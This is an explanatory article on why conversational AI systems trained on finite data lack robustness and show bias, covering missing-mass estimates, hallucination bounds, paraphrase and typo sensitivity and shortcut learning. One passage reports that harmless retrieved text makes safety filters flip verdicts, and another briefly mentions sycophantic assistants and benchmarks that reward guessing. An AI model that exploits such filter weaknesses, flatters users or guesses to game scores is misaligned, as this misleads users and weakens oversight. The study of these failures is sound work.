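# Limited robustness and bias in conversational AI systems trained on finite data

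## Conversational systems, robustness and bias: the basic ideas

A conversational AI system is software that accepts typed or spoken language from a person and replies in kind. Examples include phone assistants, customer-service bots and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Almost all of them now use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to a large collection of text, speech and human judgments instead of writing the replies by hand. The collection is finite and covers some people and subjects far more than others, but users can say anything. A system may therefore behave well on the inputs its developers tried and badly on others, which is a lack of robustness. It may also depart from some standard, such as accuracy or equal treatment, in a consistent direction, which is bias.

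### The path of one spoken question

In a typical voice system, a speech recogniser converts audio into text and passes it to a language model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked such a system which city a mountie at a subway stop is probably in. The expected answer is Toronto, but the recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue pointing to Canada, and the language model answered New York. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, list this kind of error propagation among the drawbacks of chaining components, along with added delay and the loss of tone of voice when speech becomes plain text. However, chaining also lets engineers read the text between stages and see where things went wrong.

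An input filter comes after the recogniser and blocks or flags some requests before the main model runs. An output filter does the same for finished replies before they leave the system. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes both. Many filters are language models with a narrower task.

The main language model sits between the two filters. Its input usually includes the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation as well as the user's question. It may also include documents just retrieved by a search program, and notes about the user from earlier sessions (the system's memory). The model builds a reply piece by piece from this one long text, and a speech synthesiser then reads the reply out.

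Text added to help one component of a conversational system can make another less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filter models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Although the requests were just as harmful as before, the filters reversed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the reversals went from right to wrong. For filters that judge replies, the reversal rate was 8.4%. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

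Some systems merge the stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* gives developers a choice between a chain, a single model that takes in and produces speech, and a live speaking model that hands the reasoning to a separate backend. Chains are still common in commercial assistants, according to *X-Talk* (2025), a paper that defends the design. Merging the stages removes the visible boundaries between them, but not necessarily the errors. Ultravox, a model that takes audio directly, also placed the mountie in New York. Billa compared it with a chain built on the same language model. When both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time, and in 81% of those joint errors both had the words right, which places the fault in the language model they shared.

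### How the language model gets its behaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each word or word fragment in a very large body of text from what precedes it. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This objective has no term for truth or fairness, so the model learns how the text tends to continue, including its common mistakes and prejudices. Rare wordings and subjects have little influence on the model, and absent ones have none. In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the data.

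Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model example conversations and reward it for correct answers when a program can check them, such as the result of a calculation. For other replies, they ask people which of two is better and train a reward model on these judgments. In the usual version, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Further training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring replies. Developers also use this stage to set policies. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes building stricter rules for users under 18 into post-training.

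Users don't interact directly with the reward model or the automated judge, but both affect the replies they get. The automated judge is a language model that grades replies during testing because human grading is slow and expensive. Eskenazi and Zhao (2020), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents*, point out that developers use evaluation measures both to compare systems and to train them, so a mistake in the measure can end up in the model. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, found an elementary mistake of this kind when they ran an automatic hate-speech detector over technical-support chats. It had flagged talk of "killing a process", which means closing a program.

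### Why open-ended conversation is harder than a fixed task

Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, distinguish conversational systems from other software by their unrestricted input and their exchanges over many turns. By contrast, a program that sorts news items into four topics has four possible outputs and fairly predictable input. Users of a conversational system can phrase the same request in countless ways, and can move from a question about homework to one about medication. Even if a user had only ten distinct things to say at each turn, a ten-turn conversation could take ten billion paths, and any test covers only a tiny fraction of them.

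Replies are also harder to grade than topic labels, because a news item has one correct topic but most remarks have several good replies. Eskenazi and Zhao call this the one-to-many problem of dialogue. A measure that compares each reply with a single reference answer gives lower scores to good replies that differ from it.

The system's replies also become part of the input for its later replies, so an early misunderstanding can affect everything after it. If the system has memory, the misunderstanding can persist after the conversation ends. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request for action. For example, if the system mishears the name of a city, the mistake does little harm while the user can still correct it, but more once the system has booked the train.

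### Robustness, shift and bias defined

Accuracy is how close an answer is to the true or accepted one. NIST, the US standards institute, has adopted an international standard that defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances vary. A conversational system is robust if it still behaves acceptably when inputs differ from those its developers trained or tested it on.

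Let e(x) be the probability that the system gives an unacceptable reply to input x, and let P(x) be the share of x among all inputs. The average failure rate is the sum of P(x)·e(x) over all inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between P in training and P in use. Robustness concerns how much the average failure rate rises when P changes. Worst-case robustness depends only on the largest e(x) in a stated set of inputs, including inputs chosen to cause failure. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes natural from adversarial robustness. Learning theorists sometimes define robustness more narrowly. In *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), a learning algorithm is robust if its error on a test input stays close to its error on a similar training input. This property does not limit the error on inputs unlike any in the training data.

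A system that is more accurate under clean conditions can be less robust to noise. In a comparison by Billa, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether a sentence was positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy on clean recordings, two points better than a chain that used the recogniser Whisper. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini fell to 80.2% and the chain only to 85.8%. She et al. measure robustness without regard to accuracy. Their "flip rate" is the share of cases in which a filter's verdict changes when harmless text is added, whether or not either verdict was correct.

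Shifts also happen slowly, without anyone adding noise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Google built a model in 2008 that predicted flu outbreaks from search queries. It worked at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. The full causes of the error remain unknown, but people's search habits had changed, partly because Google had changed its own product.

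Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally as deviation from a standard. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so a claim of bias needs to state its standard. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data come only from Pittsburgh. Its model may match Pittsburgh's drivers perfectly and still be badly off for the United States as a whole. For conversational systems, it makes sense to add that the deviation must be systematic and directional, because otherwise every mistake would count as bias. Random errors tend to cancel over many cases, while bias shifts the average away from the standard.

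A bias can exist without being unfair, because unfairness is a further moral judgment. For example, OpenAI deliberately applies stricter rules to users under 18, and most people would probably defend this unequal treatment. Danks and London argue that developers may sometimes even need statistically skewed training data to meet a moral standard, for instance when existing healthcare records reflect an unjust status quo.

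### Three systems with the same accuracy

Three invented systems, each right 90% of the time, put these definitions to work.

A system that gets a random tenth of all questions wrong, whoever asks and however they phrase them, is inaccurate but not biased, because its errors have no direction. It is also not fragile in the ordinary sense, because its accuracy stays at 90% when the speakers or the subjects change. It does fail a worst-case test, because any input can produce a wrong answer. Someone who asks the same question seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

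Another system serves a population in which 20% speak a minority dialect. It fails dialect speakers 30% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time, which again averages out at 10%. Measured against the standard of equal treatment, this is a bias. It is also a robustness failure, because the system's behaviour is acceptable for one way of speaking but not for another. If the same system is used in a town where half the people speak the dialect, its average failure rate rises to 17.5%. Gaps of this sort are well known in real systems. Eskenazi and Zhao, for example, mention poor speech recognition for children, older people and non-native speakers.

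Now take an assistant that tells everyone to buy a home, in a place where buying suits 90 of every 100 people who ask and renting suits the other ten. Rewording the question or changing the speaker's accent makes no difference, so its flip rate is zero. It is robust to all these changes and plainly biased toward buying. Whether it treats people equally depends on the standard. Everyone gets the same advice, but the people who ought to rent get bad advice every time. If house prices then rise until buying suits only half of those who ask, accuracy drops to 50% and the bias has become a robustness failure too. (A slant need not point the same way for everyone. A sycophantic assistant leans toward whatever each user already believes.)

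Overall accuracy cannot distinguish between these systems, and it also does not show how serious each failure is. Researchers at Princeton University noted in a comment to NIST about AI agents that a standard accuracy score counts a wrongly formatted result and a deleted database as one failure each.

### From Tay to general-purpose assistants

Both problems were visible before today's language models. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and took it offline after it posted racial slurs. According to Henderson and colleagues, the slurs and racial biases were in the content Tay learned from.

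Their own paper appeared a year later and listed bias and adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors) among the problems of data-driven dialogue, along with privacy, safety, reproducibility and the special risks of learning by trial and error. An automatic detector labelled 0.63% of the messages in a Twitter dataset as hate speech and 3.63% as offensive. A dialogue model trained on that dataset produced similar rates, 0.65% and 4.06%, when it drew its replies at random according to their probabilities. When it searched for the most probable reply instead, the rates fell to 0.01% and 0.21%, which suggests that how a system chooses its words can matter as much as what it learned. To test adversarial examples, the team made tiny edits to users' messages. Dropping one letter from a remark that the film *Inside Out* was really funny changed the reply from enthusiastic agreement to "i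 didn't really find it funny".

Commercial products were slow to adopt such models. Eskenazi and Zhao wrote in their report on a 2019 workshop that most companies still employed many people to write rules by hand, even though American homes already had more than 50 million conversational agents. Handwritten rules limit what a system can talk about, and therefore also limit the ways it can behave unexpectedly.

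General-purpose assistants no longer have that limit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, builds websites and games from a typed request and asks the user a question when the answer could change the result. Testing has changed accordingly. Henderson and colleagues altered single letters, whereas OpenAI now tests the model with automated attackers that adjust their approach over many turns. It counts a defence as successful only if none of the attempts obtains unsafe help.

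## What finite training data leaves uncovered

However many conversations a developer's testers try, users will have others that no tester tried and that closely resemble nothing in the training data. The argument for expecting this goes as follows:

1. Training data are a finite sample of language and human judgments.
2. Kinds of request have a long tail. A few are very common and a great many are rare, so the missing mass stays appreciable even for a large sample.
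3. Fitting the sample does not settle how a model behaves outside it.

Therefore a conversational system will handle some conversations in ways that no data or test determined. It may handle them well, but the developers' data and tests do not guarantee that.

Hardly anyone disputes that training data are finite. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) explain in *Position* why collecting more data cannot make them complete: speakers can always form new sentences, and they keep adding concepts, customs and needs to talk about. The data are also not a random sample of what users will ask, since most pretraining text was written by people for other people. Claims about the long tail and the limits of fitting need more defence than the claim that the data are finite.

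### Estimating what a sample misses

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the missing mass, which is the share of requests whose kind does not appear in the sample. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces the method to their codebreaking in the Second World War. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample (the singletons) divided by the sample size. If 100,000 logged requests contain 8,000 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 8%.

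This works because the next request is in almost the same position as a request taken out of the log and compared with the other 99,999. The kind of the removed request is absent from the rest exactly when that request is a singleton, so 8% of the requests were new relative to the rest. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected estimate, the sum of p·(1 − p)^(n−1). The expected missing mass is nearly equal, at the sum of p·(1 − p)^n.

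The estimate of missing mass, the probability that a new request is of a kind absent from the training data, is precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites an earlier proof that the estimate's average error is at most 1/n in either direction, where n is the number of requests sampled. It also shows that the mean squared error for the worst-case mix of request kinds is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and Skorski later proved that the lower figure is correct. With 100,000 requests, the typical error is at most a quarter of a percentage point. If the missing mass is 8%, ten unrelated requests have a 57% chance of including at least one of an unseen kind, not counting any errors that build up from turn to turn.

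The estimate is this precise only under two conditions. First, the next request must come from the same mix as the sample, so a company that launches its assistant in a new country can't rely on an estimate from the old one. Second, someone must decide what counts as a kind. The missing mass is close to 100% if every distinct wording is a kind, because nearly all long messages are then singletons, and close to zero if the kinds are broad subjects such as cooking and law. The useful classification for this argument is one in which learning to handle one kind helps little with another. No agreed list of such kinds exists, so the 8% is an illustration and not a measurement of any real assistant.

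### How slowly the gap closes

More data shrinks the missing mass, at a rate that depends on how common the rare kinds are. With a fixed number of equally common kinds, the missing mass falls exponentially with the number of training examples, n, and soon becomes negligible. If frequencies instead follow a power law, with the k-th most common kind having probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)) for some positive β, the missing mass falls only as n^(−β/(1+β)). *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derived this exponent for a simple learner, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the same result with its constant factor.

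A sample of n requests will probably include a given kind of request if n times that kind's probability exceeds one, which holds up to about rank n^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of the kinds beyond rank K falls as K^(−β). Substituting n^(1/(1+β)) for K shows that the total probability of the kinds the sample probably misses falls roughly as n^(−β/(1+β)).

Under a power law with exponent 1.25, where β is 0.25, the sample covers kinds up to about rank n^0.8, and the missing mass falls as n^−0.2. Halving the missing mass therefore takes 32 times the data, since 32^0.2 is 2. A developer whose missing mass is 8% with 100,000 requests needs 3.2 million to reach 4%, about 100 million to reach 2%, and over 3 billion to reach 1%.

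The next table applies the formula from *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* to four exponents.

| Exponent of the power law | Missing mass at 100,000 requests | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2% | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 11% | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | 39% | 2,048 times as much |

The premise about the long tail depends heavily on the distribution's exponent, which nobody has established for conversations. A large company could solve most of the problem by collecting more data if the exponent were 2, but not if it were 1.1. The calculation also assumes that a learner fails on each kind of conversation until it has seen an example and succeeds from then on. Real models generalise to kinds they haven't seen, which is the main objection to the argument.

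### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

Even a model that fits its training data perfectly must respond to inputs the data do not cover, and usually many different ways of responding are equally consistent with the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that the developers set aside from the same source as the training data. Because of that shared source, the held-out data have the same gaps as the training data.

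The paper uses epidemics as one illustration. In the standard model, each infected person infects others at one daily rate and recovers at another, and the number of infected people at first grows at the difference between the two. Infection and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 therefore produce the same early growth as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, so someone who fits the model to the early weeks of an outbreak can't tell which pair is right. But the model forecasts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 9% with the second.

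The same thing happens with language. The researchers built 100 predictors from BERT, an early language model, varying only the random choices made in training. All of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between their outputs and gender ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who picked the predictor with the best test score could have picked one with a correlation anywhere in that range without knowing it.

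A model's behaviour in such cases depends on its design, its random starting values, and the order of its training examples, none of which anyone chose with that behaviour in mind. Developers can add a test for gender bias and pick a model that passes, but this doesn't settle the behaviour they haven't thought to test, which an attacker may look for. BERT is tiny by today's standards, and larger models may well vary less from copy to copy. This is hard to check because few developers could afford to train a hundred copies of a leading model.

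### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a theorem supporting the finite-data argument for one kind of failure, hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, so a model can't infer the ones its training data omit. Its example is a sentence reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a named restaurant last Tuesday.

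The theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

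The missing mass is the share of real text made up of arbitrary facts that the training data happen to omit. A calibrated model has to give statements it has never seen a total probability about equal to the missing mass. It has no way to tell which of these statements are true, and for every true statement about somebody's lunch there are vast numbers of false ones, so almost all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

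By the Good-Turing estimate, the missing mass is close to the share of singletons, and this gives the bound. With probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ S − C − 300·F/H − 7/√n,

where S is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents n, C measures the departure from calibration, and F/H is the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Suppose S is 20%, there are a million documents, and each fact has a million false counterparts. The last two terms then come to less than one percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model would produce a false statement at least 19% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated algorithm whose rate does not exceed S, so no much stronger bound can hold in general.

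The proof assumes error-free training data, at most one fact per document, no prompt, and no unseen statement that is much more likely than the others to be true. Errors in the data would probably make hallucination more common. Relaxing other assumptions could make it rarer, and Kalai and Vempala accept that this might happen when a document contains several facts. Singletons are probably common in real data. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data, a constant share of the distinct items often appears only once, however large the dataset grows, and that developers also deliberately remove duplicates.

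The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It does not apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. It also gives no reason to expect invented books and articles, because real ones usually appear many times in the data, in catalogues, on web pages and in other people's references. Yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 in a case involving invented precedents. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models' limited capacity may be the cause.

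In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

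A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, without contradicting the theorem, because the bound includes a calibration term, C. A system that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, but it predicts text very poorly and is therefore badly calibrated, so C is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Hallucination is therefore inevitable only for calibrated models that come straight from pretraining. Post-training can make a model less calibrated, as happened with GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

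Scoring rules have discouraged models from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the other gave partial credit. When abstaining gets no credit and wrong answers aren't penalized, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing with a chance p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%.

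### New sentences and familiar problems

A new sentence does not always pose a new problem. People can add a pair of six-digit numbers they have never seen before, and most new sentences combine familiar words in familiar constructions. Wagner and colleagues give the example of "a red sports car", in which the colour and the type of car are separate conditions. Someone who understands each part can understand the combination. If a model learns the parts and the rules for combining them, the number of unseen sentences is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

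I think this objection defeats the crudest form of the argument, in which every unseen input is a likely failure.

A model that learns general rules may still fail on some examples, because the rules may have a long tail of their own. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data in which rules build each example out of parts, and those parts out of smaller parts. The rules' frequencies follow a power law, so a few are common and many are rare. A learner masters a rule once the training data contains enough examples of it. If the learned rules account for a share g of all rule uses and each example needs r rules, the error rate is 1 − g^r. With 99% coverage and eight rules per example, the learner fails on 7.7% of examples.

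Structure helps the learner greatly, since a modest number of rules can generate a vast number of sentences. But in this model the uncovered share of rule uses shrinks with the same exponent as before, β/(1+β). These gaps may matter less in real conversations, because context often makes up for one unfamiliar element.

Some failures also come from limits of the model rather than gaps in the data, and a better model removes them. Kalai and colleagues describe the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" in both cases. It can't match "her mind" and "his mind" to the right sentences, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. A more recent example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In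 ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Proofs, tone and advice

The most impressive evidence for generalisation comes from mathematics. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant puts a minus sign on some of the products, while the permanent puts none. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)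 explains that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number, and that the proof checker Lean has verified Anthropic's proof.

The training data cannot have contained a proof that nobody had found, and the proof did more than rearrange textbook steps. Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, worked through it and found "relatively advanced new techniques" that connect algebra with Euclidean geometry. Models can therefore go beyond their data. Even spectacular success there is compatible with the finite-data argument, which requires only that fitting the data does not determine what happens beyond them.

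It is less clear how far such success extends to other kinds of conversation. Unlike the training data, a proof checker can test any new attempt. Developers can use the results to discard failures and to train the model. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of attempts. With a perfect checker and 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Without a checker, a user who receives a single attempt gets a valid proof 1% of the time. A solved problem therefore shows that the model can find a right answer, but not that its first answer is usually right.

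Tone has no such checker. The human judgments used to train a reward model are also a finite sample, so its scores for an unusual conversation may be as poorly constrained by data as the replies it scores. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems, including one about quantum games that Henry Yuen had worked on as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the write-up disappointed him and that he found ChatGPT frustrating when he asked it to explain the ideas, partly because of its "breezy lilt". One expert's irritation is weak evidence about tone in general, but it shows that a correct proof can come with a poor explanation.

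Advice is difficult partly because requests can be incomplete. Wagner and colleagues distinguish the conditions a user states from those the user intends but leaves out, and count a reply that breaks the unstated ones as a failure. Sometimes users discover what they wanted only after seeing a reply. Suppose half the people who type "Help me write to my brother about the money" want to keep the peace and half want to be repaid. If their words and circumstances look the same, no model can serve more than half of them with a single letter. A conversational model can ask what the user wants, but even then, the results of its advice may take months to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened under different advice.

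Some of the progress in mathematics probably carries over to advice, because much advice has parts that someone can check, such as a tax threshold or the maximum dose of a drug, and a model that reasons better should also be better at noticing what a request leaves unsaid. But abstention helps less here than it does with obscure birthdays, where a system can decline to give a date, because every reply, including a refusal, has a tone and treats the user in some way.

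Fairness is hard to check one reply at a time, because a single answer can look reasonable even when the system gives worse answers to one group than to another. The difference appears only when someone compares many conversations, and the comparison covers only the groups and subjects they thought to include.

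## Why rewording a request can change the answer

Sometimes only the wording of a request is new to a system. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have the same answer, so a system that answers one correctly should also answer the other correctly. Invariance means giving equivalent answers to requests with the same meaning. The answers can use different words, but they must agree on what matters to the user, such as the city, the sum or the advice to see a doctor.

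### Measuring invariance

The simplest measure of sensitivity to wording is how often two requests with the same meaning get different answers. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so answers can differ even when the wording is identical. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers compare how often answers differ between two wordings with how often they differ when one wording is repeated.

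*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of rewording a question and repeating it unchanged. It tested four models on 402 questions, with seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

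Randomness sometimes accounts for most of the disagreement between answers to reworded questions. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about medical treatments together with summaries of the relevant clinical trials. When a model answered the same question twice, the two answers agreed about the trials' conclusion 76.2% of the time. When one question had a positive slant ("How effective is...") and the other a negative one ("How ineffective is..."), agreement was 72.0%. Most of that 28% disagreement can't be attributed to wording, because repeating the same question produced nearly 24%.

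How a model's correct answers are spread across questions also matters. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. Two wordings drawn at random then differ in correctness with probability 2A(1 − A), the disagreement rate, and k wordings all get correct answers with probability A^k. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. The first answers 80 questions in 100 correctly under every wording and always fails on the other 20, so its disagreement rate is zero. The second is right under 80% of the wordings of every question, so its disagreement rate is 32%. It gets all five of five wordings right only 33% of the time, against 80% for the first model. But it almost always gets at least one of the five right, so it suits a user who can check answers and try again. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of real models with nearly equal averages and found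 that in 53% of them, the better model in the pair changed depending on whether the user needed one success in five or five in five.

### When a rewording carries information

All these measures are valid only if the two inputs are equivalent, and some of the question pairs that Yun and colleagues used are not. "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work" give different evidence, so a careful adviser might reasonably respond to them differently. Some studies of a treatment can also show benefits while others show harm, so a question about either kind of study deserves its own answer.

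Adding a false detail to a request should also change the reply. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four leading models on multiple-choice questions about recent news. The models scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions. When the questions contained a factual error, Grok 4 still scored 70%, but GPT-5 fell from 88% to 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. The right response to a false premise is to point it out, so this is a serious failure of accuracy rather than of invariance.

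Researchers need to check that their rewordings keep the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues had two language models judge each paraphrase, and human annotators agreed with the verdicts on 97–98% of the pairs they examined. This check works well for a question about a capital city, but it is much harder for a patient's message, in which a more dramatic description may be a matter of style or a sign of worse pain.

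### How a model learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning is one reason wording can matter when it shouldn't. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without being what makes it right. Zhang (2021), in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example of words like "not" and "bad", which often appear in negative opinions but do not always signal one.

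Suppose a developer trains a model to decide which patients need to visit a clinic, using 1,000 invented patient messages. Half the patients need a visit, and most of those write in an alarmed tone. The table gives the counts for the training messages and for 1,000 later users.

| Tone of message | Training: needs a visit | Training: can stay at home | In use: needs a visit | In use: can stay at home |
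|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 450 | 50 | 300 | 250 |
| Calm | 50 | 450 | 200 | 250 |

Training favors whatever reduces errors. Tone is easy to detect and present in every message, whereas the symptoms that matter vary by illness, and many are rare. The rule "alarmed means visit" gets 900 of the 1,000 training messages right, which leaves only 100 exceptions to push the model toward learning about symptoms. Held-out messages from the same clinic have the same pattern, so the test score is also about 90% and doesn't reveal that the model relies on tone.

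The later users include more anxious people with minor complaints and more stoical people with serious ones. The rule now gives the right advice to 550 of 1,000 users. Of the rest, 200 need a visit but get advice to stay at home, and 250 get advice to visit the clinic when they don't need to. The rule also breaks invariance, since a patient who rewrites an alarmed message calmly gets the opposite advice about the same symptoms.

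Real models learn from far more varied data, and a changed answer does not prove that the model used a shortcut. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy on medical exam questions dropped substantially after researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". The model could have been picking answers that looked familiar, but the altered questions are also harder because the model has to rule out every other option.

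### Paraphrases and the way researchers score them

Average scores hide much of the effect of paraphrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. GPT-4o solved 79.2% of a set of advanced maths problems in their original wording, and the same share when the researchers took the majority result over several paraphrases. The two results differed on 9.7% of the problems, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the group's later work with more than twenty models, the median model's success depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions, 37% of general-knowledge questions and 20–24% of maths and tool-use tasks.

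Some earlier studies reported far larger swings, even in average scores. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, trace much of this to rigid scoring. An automatic scorer may look for an exact phrase, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the option labels, and so mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model instead judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

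This is good evidence that the dramatic swings in averages came mainly from the scoring, but it does not show that individual answers are stable. Human graders checked a sample of the answers, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on a set of difficult science questions. The templates also did not change the question itself, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when users phrase the question differently.

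### Typing errors

People can usually read "porblem" without difficulty, but a language model reads text as a sequence of word fragments, and a misspelling can break one familiar fragment into several rare ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one letter in a tenth of the words in questions from four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic. When they replaced letters with neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on. These figures rest on 100 questions per test, so the gap between the modes is a rough estimate, but extra reasoning clearly did not solve the problem. Adding "um" or "you know" had little effect on the smaller models in the main experiment, which suggests that accuracy falls because of broken words rather than extra length.

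Part of the loss is unavoidable because a typo can change the question itself. If someone types 61 instead of 16, no reader could recover the original number. In arithmetic problems that four smaller models had previously solved, swapping adjacent characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap hit a number and 33% of the time when it didn't. But damaged numbers can't explain all of the loss, because accuracy also fell on common-sense questions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, dropped from 89.2% to 72.5% on a test about everyday physical objects.

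Altering one word in ten is a large change, and the effect varies between tests. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typing errors lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test but had no clear effect on a very difficult science test. In a small test by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to its normal accuracy when words were replaced by similar-sounding ones, a mistake that speech recognisers make.

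Typing errors also lowered accuracy on a Chinese maths test by 30 points. That result does not show whether a question gets the same answer in Chinese as in English. Faghih and colleagues used only English benchmarks and left other languages to future work. Within English, Yun and colleagues compared technical questions with plain ones, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". Answers to the plain questions were no more sensitive to a positive or negative slant, perhaps because the models had the same trial summaries either way.

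### Tone and medical advice

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues rewrote about 200 patient messages in nine ways and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models, all now old. The rewrites included typing errors, extra spaces, a change of the patient's gender, and uncertain or colourful language. Advice on whether the patient should manage the problem at home shifted by about 7–9% on average. Colourful language shifted it most, by 12.9%, and typing errors shifted it by 7.0%.

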